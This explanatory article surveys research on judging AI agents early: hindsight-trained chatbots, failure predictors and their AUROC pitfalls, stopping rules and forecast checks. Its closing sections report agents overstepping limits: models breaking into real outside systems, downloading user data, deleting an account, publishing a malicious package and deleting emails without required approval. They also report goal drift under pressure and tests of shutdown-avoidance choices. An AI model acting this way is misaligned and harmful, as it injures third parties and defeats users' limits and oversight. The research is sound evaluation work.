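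In an experiment, 200 people each used one of the two chatbots, decided whether to buy a product and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their needs. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. The researchers scored each decision 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product and up to 1 for buying a suitable one, with the highest score for the cheapest suitable option.

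| Average result | Trained on foresight | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before seeing the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after seeing the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

Users initially rated the two chatbots equally, but those who used the one trained on foresight would have done better on average to buy nothing. Training on foresight also made the early rating less informative. Among people who used the chatbot trained on hindsight, those who were more satisfied at first tended to make better decisions. Among people who used the other chatbot, early satisfaction had no significant link to the quality of their decisions. An early measure can therefore be a reasonable guide until developers train a model to score well on it.

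Training used simulated consequences, and the simulation could be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight still helps because the simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot claimed about the product. The chatbot can make a shopper expect 8K resolution, but it gains nothing if the simulated television lacks it.

Shopping is an easy case, because one fact about a product is enough to tell whether the purchase was a mistake. Liang and colleagues expect processes with many stages to need more elaborate simulations. For the translation project, a year of use is hard to simulate, but a reviewer could run the translated program on last month's real data before deciding whether to reward the work.

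## Predicting success or failure while an agent is still working

Besides milestones, the record of an unfinished run includes every command the agent has run, every error message and everything the agent has written about its own progress. Several research groups have trained predictors on such records to estimate, during a run, the chance that it will succeed. A value function estimates the same chance, but these groups mostly use their estimates to stop runs that are likely to fail.

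### How to build a predictor

Researchers take finished runs, cut each one off after its first step, its second step and so on, and label each partial run with the final outcome. A failed run of 30 steps gives about 30 examples of unfinished runs that will fail. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into groups, then learns which features go with failure.

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses two classifiers during an agent's run, one to detect signs of success and the other to detect signs of failure. As soon as either is confident enough, the system stops the run and records the predicted outcome. The classifiers use features of the agent's behaviour, such as how many files it has edited, when it first ran a test and how often it has repeated an action. They also use summaries of the text of the task, the commands and the output. If the benchmark publishes a correct solution,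 they compare it with the files the agent has touched. The study used more than 21,000 runs on three benchmarks.

In one example, an agent had to correct a function that returned file paths with the wrong kind of slash. It made the right one-line change at step 23 and spent the remaining 22 steps testing. An evaluator with the reference solution could have stopped the run at step 23 and recorded the same result.

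Two other kinds of feature come from the model itself. The agent can rate its confidence from 0 to 100 at every step, which is the main signal in *Last Step Matters*. Researchers can also read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted a simple classifier to these activations after each of the agent's first six rounds. Reading activations requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell closed models don't usually give.

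The last part is the threshold for stopping, which researchers often set using past successes because stopping a good run is the more worrying mistake. If 200 past runs succeeded and the owner is willing to lose 5% of successes, the threshold is the score that only ten of those runs ever reached. A run counts if it reached that score at even one check, because a single false alarm would end it.

Showing with confidence that successful runs will survive the checks takes a lot of data. If all n successful runs in a fresh sample survive, the owner can be 95% confident that the true survival rate is at least 0.05^(1/n). With 114 successful runs, that bound is 97.4%. Raising it to 99% would take 299 successful runs with no false alarms.

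### Reported savings

Two other systems use small language models to read the latest part of the record. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) trained one on the task description and the last eight steps. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used only the last three steps and the step number. The table gives the main results of all four systems.

| System | Tested on | Saving | Mistakes |
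|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Programming, computer work by text command, and tool use | 13–26% of steps | Wrong outcome for 3–11% of stopped runs |
| Ruan and colleagues | Simulated shopping and a crafting game, with small models | 25–60% of generated tokens | About 10% of successes lost |
| Wang and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, four models | 15–20% of tokens | About 5% of successes lost |
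| Liang and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.5% of the cost per solved task | 1% of successes lost |

Part of the saving comes from the tendency of failed runs to be longer. For one model, Qwen3.6-27B, Wang and colleagues' monitor saved 20.4% of tokens, while a rule that used only the number of steps saved 11.4%. The monitor stopped 13.4% of the runs, and about a quarter of those would have succeeded. The success rate therefore fell from 66.6% to about 63.4%, while the tokens used per solved task fell by 16%.

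Liang and colleagues give a formula for when stopping lowers the cost per solved task. Let g be the share of running costs that stopping avoids, m the cost of monitoring as a share of the same total, and r the share of successes lost. The cost per solved task is multiplied by

(1 − g + m)/(1 − r),

so stopping pays only if g is greater than m + r. On SWE-bench Verified their monitor avoided about 7% of costs, added 1.5% and lost 1% of successes, which gives 0.955. That result depends on very few runs. The monitor stopped only nine of 425, six of which would have failed.

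A better predictor can cost more than it saves. Claude Opus 5, reading the same excerpts from runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, predicted failures much better than the small monitor (0.75 against 0.56 on the paper's version of AUROC). It avoided 16% of running costs, but its reading added 44.9%, so each solved task cost 35% more.

The cost per solved task can also fall even when many successful runs are lost. On a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, the small monitor cut this cost by 24% for GPT-5.6 Luna but stopped 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded. The measure accounts for that loss only if the owner can replace each lost success at the average price, which may not be true for someone who needs one particular program.

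### Two tasks and twenty runs

The tests of all four systems pool runs of many tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows why this makes the results hard to interpret. One agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each. It solved the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor that uses nothing from the runs could give every run of the first task a 10% risk of failure and every run of the second a 90% risk.

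Pairing each of the ten failed runs with each of the ten successful runs gives 100 pairs. In 81 pairs, the failed run is from the hard task and the successful one is from the easy task, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In one pair, the tasks are reversed, so it ranks them incorrectly. In the remaining 18 pairs, both runs are from the same task and have the same predicted risk, so each pair counts as half. The AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90 overall, but 0.50 within each task.

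AUROC over all runs together is called pooled AUROC. Within-task AUROC counts only pairs in which the same agent attempted the same task. If w is the share of such pairs, then

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × AUROC for all other pairs.

In the example, this is 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90. As the number of tasks grows, w shrinks. With 250 tasks of each kind, same-task pairs would make up 0.07% of the total, so a predictor that went from guessing to perfect on those pairs would raise its pooled AUROC by less than 0.0004.

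### What remains within a task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured both figures on public collections of runs in which agents attempted the same tasks repeatedly. The table shows results for predictors that used the early part of each run.

| Collection | Agent's model | Runs | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, after 5 turns | Three Llama 3 models | 80,036 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
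| SWE-rebench, after 2 to 20 turns | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 67,074 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.49–0.50 |
| LiveClawBench | 17 models | 6,834 | 0.73–0.75 | 0.50–0.54 |

A fourth collection had ten attempts by each of two models at 500 tasks, along with the data needed to reconstruct their activations. Classifiers that read these activations during the first ten turns had an average AUROC of 0.51 within tasks. The test could have detected an AUROC of about 0.55 for one of the models, so a strong early signal is unlikely but a weak one is possible. Ruan and colleagues reported AUROCs of up to 0.86 after a single round, but these were pooled across tasks. They ran every task four or eight times, so their data could also be used to calculate a within-task figure.

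The researchers also trained and tested *EarlyEval* on the SWE-rebench runs. Before the agent had done anything, pooled AUROC was as high as 0.72 and within-task AUROC was 0.50. Within-task AUROC stayed between 0.45 and 0.52 over the first five steps and was still below 0.58 at the end of the run. This suggests that the savings Shi and colleagues reported on other benchmarks came largely from recognising hard tasks, though it doesn't contradict those savings.

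The signal gets stronger as some runs progress. Among SWE-agent runs that lasted at least ten turns, within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. Both figures cover the same runs, so the rise is not due to short runs dropping out. For Qwen3-Coder-480B, within-task AUROC did not rise in this way over the first 20 turns.

Failures of stronger models also seem harder to predict. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, the correlation between a model's ability and within-task AUROC was −0.66. AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The collection has only about 1,000 same-task pairs, or roughly 60 per model, so each model's AUROC is very imprecise. The Llama models show the same pattern with more data. After ten turns, AUROC was 0.64 for the smallest model and 0.57 for the largest.

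As another check, Wang and colleagues had the same model restart the task from scratch whenever their monitor raised an alarm. The new attempt should succeed more often than the old one would have if the alarm had detected a bad run, but about as often if it had only detected a hard task. The table is calculated from their results for 500 runs per model, with a target of losing 10% of successes.

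| Model | Success rate, all runs | Runs with an alarm | Success if left alone | Success after a fresh start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 167 | 14% | 22% |
| Gemma4-31B | 62% | 109 | 28% | 37% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 67% | 109 | 30% | 33% |

The alarms clearly picked out runs that were likely to fail. But fresh attempts at the same tasks were also likely to fail, so the monitor mostly detected task difficulty. This happened even though its training included pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task, and it could not raise alarms in the first 20 steps. For the weakest model, the alarms did give a modest signal about the run itself, but the difference for Qwen3.6-27B was only three runs and could easily be chance.

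Wang and colleagues got better results by giving the agent the code changes from the old attempt, which it could inspect, apply or ignore in the new one. With a looser threshold, this raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%, using 44% more tokens. Starting fresh after the same alarms reached only 66.8%, so most of the improvement came from reusing earlier work.

### Measuring progress from the end

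Some studies make early prediction look easier than it is by testing predictors after a fixed fraction of each run, such as 25%. That point can't be identified during a live run, because the final length isn't known yet. In a test, it reveals the final length, since a quarter of a 40-step run is ten steps and a quarter of an 80-step run is 20. Failed runs tend to be longer, so a predictor can use the step count to predict failure even when the steps so far show no sign of trouble. This use of information from the future is called look-ahead leakage.

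Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published predictor that summarises a run as a sequence of activity types. Its AUROC was 0.63 when it was given the first 25% of each run, but 0.57 when it was given a fixed number of turns that covered about the same amount of the run. A 25% cutoff leaks information about the run's final length, and final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.61, so the leak could explain most of the difference.

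*Last Step Matters* also divides runs into tenths of their final length. It covers five models on three sets of research questions that an agent answers by searching the web. At the end of a run, the agent's stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on the model's word probabilities exceeded 0.60.

The leak is less of a problem for this result because the confidence stated at one step doesn't include the number of steps so far. That confidence could still depend on the number of steps if agents grow more or less confident as they work. Any effect of the leak would normally raise the early figures, so the true signal at the halfway point is probably no stronger than reported. The study also pools tasks, which would tend to inflate both the early and the final figures.

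In the same study, a second model read the record so far and looked for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through a run, its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. But an agent has had more time to repeat searches halfway through a long run than halfway through a short one, so some of this advantage may come from run length. A test after a fixed number of steps would show how much of the advantage remains.

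### Changes of direction

The researchers think the early signal is weak because agents often give up one line of search and try another. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, 87% of runs included at least one such change, with an average of 8.5 per run. Confidence in a search that the agent is about to abandon is weak evidence about the final answer.

In one task, an agent had to find a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters of Nobel laureates, and then combined the two. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over these four steps, although the agent was getting closer to the answer. The next page it opened was about the right man, and its confidence rose to 85%.

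The data fit this explanation. For one model, confidence was close to useless as a predictor one step before the last change of direction, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.57 depending on question difficulty. Five steps after that change, the AUROCs were between 0.74 and 0.82. The improvement appears within groups of questions of similar difficulty, so difficulty alone can't explain it. However, an owner watching the run can't tell which change will be the last.

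Another, simpler possible cause is the wording of the main prompt, which asked the agent how likely its current step was to find useful information rather than how likely it was to answer the question. Two other prompts did ask about reaching the correct answer, and they produced the same pattern for one model on two of the benchmarks. But they still asked about continuing on the current path, so a low estimate could be correct even if the run later changed direction and succeeded.

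Confidence was more informative in a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. For three models, AUROCs at the halfway point were between 0.66 and 0.78. Agents changed direction about a quarter as often as on BrowseComp, perhaps because their earlier commands had changed files and they couldn't just start a new search. The translation project is more like these tasks than BrowseComp. However, these figures are also pooled, and an agent may be less confident just because the task is hard.

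### When stopping a run pays

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs to test how much the two kinds of information help. Each simulated owner had a fixed number of tokens and tried to solve as many different tasks as possible. One took the tasks in order, another chose them using a different model's success rates, and others stopped a run after five turns if a predictor gave it a high risk of failure.

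Choosing tasks by difficulty helped immediately. With 2 million tokens, one model solved 53 tasks when the owner took them in turn and 162 when the owner chose by difficulty. It would have solved 173 if the owner had known its true success rate on every task. The comparison somewhat favors choosing by difficulty, because the owners who did so also knew each task's average token use from the complete records. Some of the gain may come from picking tasks that used few tokens.

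Stopping runs early did not help. On 250 tasks attempted by the other model, choosing tasks by difficulty and also using the predictor solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks on average, depending on the budget, than choosing by difficulty alone, though the drop could be chance. Using the predictor alone was no better than taking tasks in turn. In simulations with more accurate predictors, stopping became worthwhile at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and about 0.93 with 5 million. Real early predictors reached only 0.50 to 0.55.

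A small example shows why the requirement is so high. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and every run costs $10.

| Policy | Solved tasks per $100 |
|---|---|
| Take easy and hard tasks in turn | 5.0 |
| Choose only easy tasks | 9.0 |
| Easy tasks, stopping at $5 with a weak predictor | 8.0 |
| Easy tasks, stopping at $5 with a perfect predictor | 9.5 |

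The weak predictor catches 30% of failures but also stops 20% of the runs that would have succeeded, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.55. Only one run in ten fails on easy tasks, so most of the runs it stops there would have succeeded. Even the perfect predictor adds little on these tasks, because failures are rare and half of a failing run's cost has already been spent by the time of the check.

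The limits of 0.84 and 0.93 apply only to one model, one set of tasks and a check after five turns. When the researchers repeated the simulation on the SWE-rebench runs, even a perfect predictor made no difference with budgets of up to 10 million tokens and began to help only at 25 million. A larger budget makes stopping more useful because the owner runs out of easy tasks and has to attempt ones that often fail.

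The owner of the translation project has only one task, so the choice is different. Suppose a predictor puts the risk of failure at 90% on day two. With $8,000 still to spend and a success worth $40,000, continuing would lose $4,000 on average, so the owner should stop. Whether to start again depends on why the risk is high. If nine in ten attempts at this project fail, starting again for $10,000 would lose $6,000 on average. If the usual risk is 40% and this run has gone badly, starting again would gain $14,000 on average. The owner can't determine which case applies from a pooled AUROC, however high it is.

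Task-level information can therefore be a good reason to stop a run, if the owner didn't have it at the start. For example, if an agent keeps finding undocumented code in the first two days, the project is harder than it looked. In the replay, the owners who chose by difficulty already had another model's results for every task, so a predictor could add less.

### Interventions that spoil good runs

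An owner may prefer to correct a run instead of stopping it. Vasudev and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Intervention Paradox* that an accurate predictor isn't enough for this either. According to Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' summary of the paper, a critic that predicted failure well on recorded runs could lower the success rate when it intervened, because it disrupted runs that would have succeeded.

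Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 review each run and send the agent advice when the run seemed to be going wrong. The weaker of two agents improved from 48.2% to 52.4%, while the stronger one fell from 66.6% to 63.4%. Neither change was quite statistically significant (p = 0.050 and p = 0.060, respectively).

When the stronger agent received advice, 24 of its 167 failures (14%) became successes and 40 of its 333 successes (12%) became failures. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, since two attempts at a task can end differently. When two-thirds of runs succeed without an intervention, it raises the overall success rate only if it rescues failing runs at more than twice the rate at which it spoils successful ones. The required ratio rises as agents improve, because a larger share of runs would already succeed.

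For web research, *Last Step Matters* recommends waiting until the run ends before acting on the agent's confidence. It compared two methods. One makes the agent reconsider whenever its confidence drops, and the other lets it finish, then starts again if its final confidence is low. The second method was more accurate on all three benchmarks for a similar number of steps. Waiting makes sense for runs of a few dozen steps, but an owner would be much less willing to do it if the run took ten days.

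### What cheap evaluation needs

The critique applies less to the main purpose of *EarlyEval*. Shi and colleagues built it for developers who retest an agent after every change, when a single pass over a benchmark can cost hundreds of dollars. These developers want to know the overall score, not which run of a task will fail. If nearly every agent fails a task, knowing which task it is gives enough information to record a failure and stop early, which saves money and is nearly always right. *EarlyEval* appeared before the critique, but it limits its claims to comparisons during development and recommends complete runs for published scores.

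Stopping early changed an agent's score by only about one or two percentage points on average, and the rankings of agents with and without early stopping had correlations between 0.96 and 0.99.

Predictors may be less reliable for agents that differ from those in their training data. If a new agent can solve 20% of the tasks that all earlier agents failed, a predictor that has learned to recognise those tasks may stop it before it succeeds. The published results show a mild version of this. On SWE-bench Verified, early stopping lowered the scores of the three best agents by 0.2 to 1.4 points, while the average score of all 16 agents rose by 0.8. On Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark, the three best lost 1.2 to 2.2 points, compared with an average loss of 0.9. A developer who thinks a change has made an agent much better should therefore let more runs finish.

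### Checking a stream of forecasts

A predictor can give a new probability at every step of a run. AUROC evaluates only how these probabilities rank from lowest to highest. According to Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, Raghu and colleagues argue that AUROC can't show whether the probabilities stay meaningful from one step to the next, and propose a proper score for the whole run. A score is proper if forecasters do best on average by giving their true beliefs.

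The simplest proper score for a single forecast is the squared error. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of failure at 40%, then 70%, then 90%, and the run fails. The squared errors are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which average about 0.15. A forecaster who stayed at 40% would average 0.36, which is worse.

When steps from many runs are combined, giving every run the same total weight keeps long runs from dominating, but it can distort the predicted risk of failure. Suppose half of the runs still going at step 10 will fail, and failed runs last 40 steps while successful ones last 20. Each step of a failed run then counts half as much as a step of a successful one, so the forecast with the best average score at step 10 is a 33% risk of failure, although the true risk is 50%. This is another form of look-ahead leakage, since the weights depend on each run's final length. Shi and colleagues weight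 their training data this way, so their classifiers' probabilities may not match the actual risk at a given step.

Some checks don't need outcomes at all. A rational forecast shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. If the owner expects the forecast to be 50% tomorrow, it should already be 50% today. In symbols, with pₜ for the forecast at time t,

E[pₜ₊₁ | everything known at time t] = pₜ.

When checking this over many runs, the owner has to include the ones that have ended. Suppose a forecaster gave each of ten runs a 60% chance of success on day one, and three have failed by day five. Those three now count as 0%, so the forecasts for the other seven should have risen to about 86% to keep the average at 60%. If they are still at 60%, the forecaster hasn't accounted for those runs surviving to day five.

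The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021) derived a second check in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. It compares how much the forecasts move with how much uncertainty they remove. Over a period from 0 to T,

movement = (p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + … + (p_T − p_{T−1})²,

uncertainty removed = p₀(1 − p₀) − p_T(1 − p_T).

For a rational forecaster, the movement in a forecast and the reduction in uncertainty are equal on average. For example, a forecast of 40% might be equally likely to become 60% or 20% tomorrow. The movement is the squared change, which is 0.2² = 0.04 either way. The uncertainty is the forecast multiplied by one minus the forecast, which is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 today. Tomorrow it will be 0.24 or 0.16, an average of 0.20, so the average reduction is also 0.04.

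Suppose the forecasts for a run on five successive days are 40%, 60%, 35%, 65% and 40%. The movement is 0.04 + 0.0625 + 0.09 + 0.0625 = 0.255, and the uncertainty removed is zero because the forecast ended where it started. One run like this doesn't prove that the forecaster is overreacting, since real news can change direction. But if 50 runs averaged 0.15 of movement and only 0.05 of uncertainty removed, the forecaster would probably be reacting too strongly to each day's test results. If the average movement were smaller than the average uncertainty removed, the forecaster would probably be reacting too slowly. The owner can calculate both averages on day five, while all 50 runs are still going.

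A forecast can pass this test without being useful, because the test can detect forecasts that misuse new information but not forecasts made without any. For example, a forecast based only on the task's difficulty stays the same throughout the run, so its movement and the uncertainty it removes are both zero until the outcome is known.

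## Whether early good conduct predicts later good conduct

The predictors described so far estimate whether a run will succeed, but a successful run can still do harm. An agent could delete a customer database on day eight of the ten-day translation project to free up disk space, then finish the project with every test passing. Here, an agent is aligned if it keeps pursuing what its users intend and stays within the limits they set. On day two, the owner wants to know whether the agent will still be aligned on day eight.

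Conduct is harder to judge early than performance. A day's work produces hundreds of test results, good and bad, but only one day's evidence of whether the agent will avoid violations. Good days don't make up for a violation. Suppose the deletion would cost $1 million, and an engineer could prevent it by supervising the whole run for $5,000. By the rule for when to act, supervision is worthwhile if the chance of a violation is above 5,000/1,000,000, or 0.5%. A 99% chance of good conduct is therefore too low to leave this agent unsupervised, even though the owner would be happy with a 99% chance of a working program.

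### What a clean record proves

If an agent has probability p of committing a violation in each run, it has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of completing n runs without one. That probability is below 5% when p is above about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. So after n runs with no violations, we can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

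After 300 one-hour runs without a violation, the agent could still have a violation rate of 1% an hour. Even if that rate never rose during a 100-hour run, the chance of at least one violation would be 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The 300 clean runs are also consistent with an agent that never breaks a rule.

The owner would need about 5,900 clean hours to get the limit for a 100-hour run down to 5%, and about 60,000 to reach the 0.5% that would make supervision unnecessary. The 5,900 hours could come from 59 runs of 100 hours or 5,900 runs of one hour. Both records give the same limit if the hazard is constant, but only the long runs provide evidence about the hundredth hour.

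Hours are a crude measure of exposure, since an agent can delete a database only when it has access to one. Shen, Zhang and colleagues instead count safety-critical opportunities in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026). If the chance of a violation, given none so far, is at least ε at every opportunity, the chance of at least one violation in n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

They also prove that a violation is certain to happen eventually if the minimum chances at successive opportunities add up to infinity, though it can take a very long time. If the chance is 1% at the first opportunity, half of 1% at the second, a third of 1% at the third and so on, the sum is infinite, but the chance of a violation in the first million opportunities is only about 13%. If the chance instead falls with the square of the number of opportunities (1%, a quarter of 1%, a ninth of 1% and so on),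 the total risk never exceeds 1.7%.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

A count of violations leaves out the times a model came close to one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the chance that each test query will produce an unwanted answer, which they call its elicitation probability. A query with a probability of 1 in 1,000 will almost always look safe if an evaluator tries it once. The researchers try it many times or, with less computation, calculate how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful answer.

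The researchers then extrapolate from the riskiest queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. For large n, −ln Q(n) tends to fall by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has a probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. Then −ln Q falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. If that continues, −ln Q will be 5.2 for one query in 10,000 and 3.9 for one in 100,000, so a developer who has not yet seen a bad answer could forecast that the riskiest of 100,000 queries will have a probability of about 2%.

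The researchers tested the method on requests for help with making dangerous substances. Forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. But across all the sizes they tried, the average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence, and this happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a normal curve.

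A second experiment gave a model up to 100,000 different sets of standing instructions and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points on questions where no instructions in the test had made the bad choice the more likely one. Such forecasts depend on good estimates of very small probabilities. Like similar work, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to improve these estimates, and it presents its method as a possible source of inputs for the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

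Small tests can therefore predict rare conduct on a much larger scale. But Jones and colleagues assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that each query is a separate request. An owner could use the method to forecast the worst conduct in the first hour of 100,000 runs, but not the conduct in the hundredth hour of a single run.

### Goals that drift

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied whether agents gradually abandon the goal in their instructions. The agents managed a portfolio in a simulated stock market. Their instructions set one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in, while news articles and emails pushed them towards another, such as profit. The drift score is how much less of the budget, as a share, went to stocks that suited the instructed goal than in a run without pressure.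 If that share was 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

After 30 rounds, the scores of four models ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with simple instructions to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 with simple instructions to minimise emissions. More forceful instructions reduced drift significantly in every case.

In a harder version, agents had instructions to pursue profit temporarily and then switch to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially when the temporary phase lasted 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in 240 runs, some with temporary phases of 64 rounds. By the rule of three, it would probably show such drift in fewer than 1.3% of runs in these settings. Agents failed to sell unsuitable stocks more often than they bought new ones, so an owner who checked only purchases would have missed much of the drift.

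Agents may drift mainly because they copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. When the researchers replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length, agents drifted much less. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agents' own replies with nonsense, drift rose as the phase got longer. These results suggest copying, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. If agents do copy themselves, early good conduct helps to cause later good conduct, but only until the task calls for a different kind of action.

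*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and clearer instructions. All the models except GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, showed practically no drift over 30 rounds of pressure. The researchers then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually drifted further. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning generally recognised the right goal but struggled to return to it. Across this and similar experiments, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

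An owner might replace a struggling agent with a newer one halfway through a project. The newer agent may have an excellent record, but only from clean starts. The takeover experiment used only one drifted run, and results differed in a simulated emergency room, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that drift in programming tasks also depends on its direction. It identifies three likely factors: the model's learned values, pressure to break the instruction, and how much material has accumulated during the run.

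### Rules that stop working

An agent can also keep pursuing its goal but stop observing a limit the user set. In an example from Shen and colleagues, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting any email. The agent complies. After many unrelated exchanges, the user asks it to continue cleaning, and it starts deleting emails without approval.

The researchers built 103 scenarios of this kind and ran each five times under four conditions. The history was either short or long, and the rule was either in the latest request or only in an earlier message. The table shows how often agents completed the task but broke the rule.

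| Model | Short history, rule in request | Short history, rule earlier | Long history, rule in request | Long history, rule earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |

An evaluator who tested GPT-5.5 only with short histories would have estimated a violation rate of 1%. The rate was about 12 times as high when the history was long and the rule had been stated early in it. A long history did not raise the rate if the request repeated the rule, so the owner of a long run can easily reduce this risk by repeating important limits.

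The researchers also built a system that finds relevant old rules, adds them to the current request and checks actions before they take effect. With this system, GPT-5.5 had no violations in 515 runs. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its violation rate is 0.6% if all the runs were independent, or 2.9% if repeated runs of the same scenario always turn out the same way.

*The Horizon Gap* warns that an agent's safety limits can also disappear silently when a summary replaces older parts of its record. It also describes Vending-Bench, which tests agents on running a simulated vending machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that suddenly broke down and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear link to how full the model's memory was, so the owner couldn't have used that to predict them.

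### Consistent and inconsistent failures

How much one clean run reveals about the next depends on whether an agent fails in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same when the model repeats a task, and variance is the part that changes. The researchers call variance as a share of total error "error-incoherence".

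Suppose two agents each write a program many times, and each program has to pass ten tests. Agent A always fails the same two tests. Agent B fails each test in a random 20% of its attempts. Both have an average error of 0.2. All of A's error is bias. B averages 0.8 out of 1 on every test, so its squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.16. B's error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, is therefore 0.16/0.2, or 80%.

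In most experiments, the study collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models. Tasks included programming and questions about science and safety. Errors became less consistent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder tasks usually take longer, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. Errors were less consistent in the longer attempts, even though average scores were similar. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but not on the hardest.

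Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, error-incoherence is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as variance falls. If total error falls from 0.20 to 0.05 while error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, variance falls from 0.10 to 0.04. The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers believe the training objective suited those tasks well. They expect a badly chosen objective to show up as bias, which could come to dominate as models improve.

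Inconsistent failures are hard to predict in a single run, but repeating a task will show how common they are. A consistent failure may be tied to one situation, so it can stay hidden through thousands of runs where that situation doesn't arise and then happen almost every time it does.

### Opportunities that arise late

Obstacles, passwords left in files and approaching deadlines may come up only after many hours of work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. In each exercise, a model had to find secret information on a target machine. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours. The table shows the three incidents that Anthropic analysed in depth.

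| Model | Actions in the run | Turning point | Share of run before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2,074 | Action 1,816: finds a real company and begins attacking it | 88% |
| Internal research model | 1,329 | Action 772: starts breaking into unrelated systems | 58% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1,881 | Action 67: commits to publishing a malicious software package | 4% |

Opus 4.7 spent its first 1,807 actions on the intended target without success. It then found a real company with almost the same name, downloaded its user data and deleted an account. A review of the first 80% of the run would have found that the agent was stuck and that its instructions did not state which systems were off limits, but no attack on an outside system.

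The research model's run contained a clearer warning, because its task became impossible almost 300 actions before the break-in, when its target automatically shut down after 24 hours. When Anthropic replayed the run with instructions that allowed the model to give up on an impossible task, it gave up every time within four turns of discovering the problem. In the fourth incident, anyone watching would have seen an early version of Opus 4.6 try to end its task eight times with a command that didn't work. It later broke into another organisation's system.

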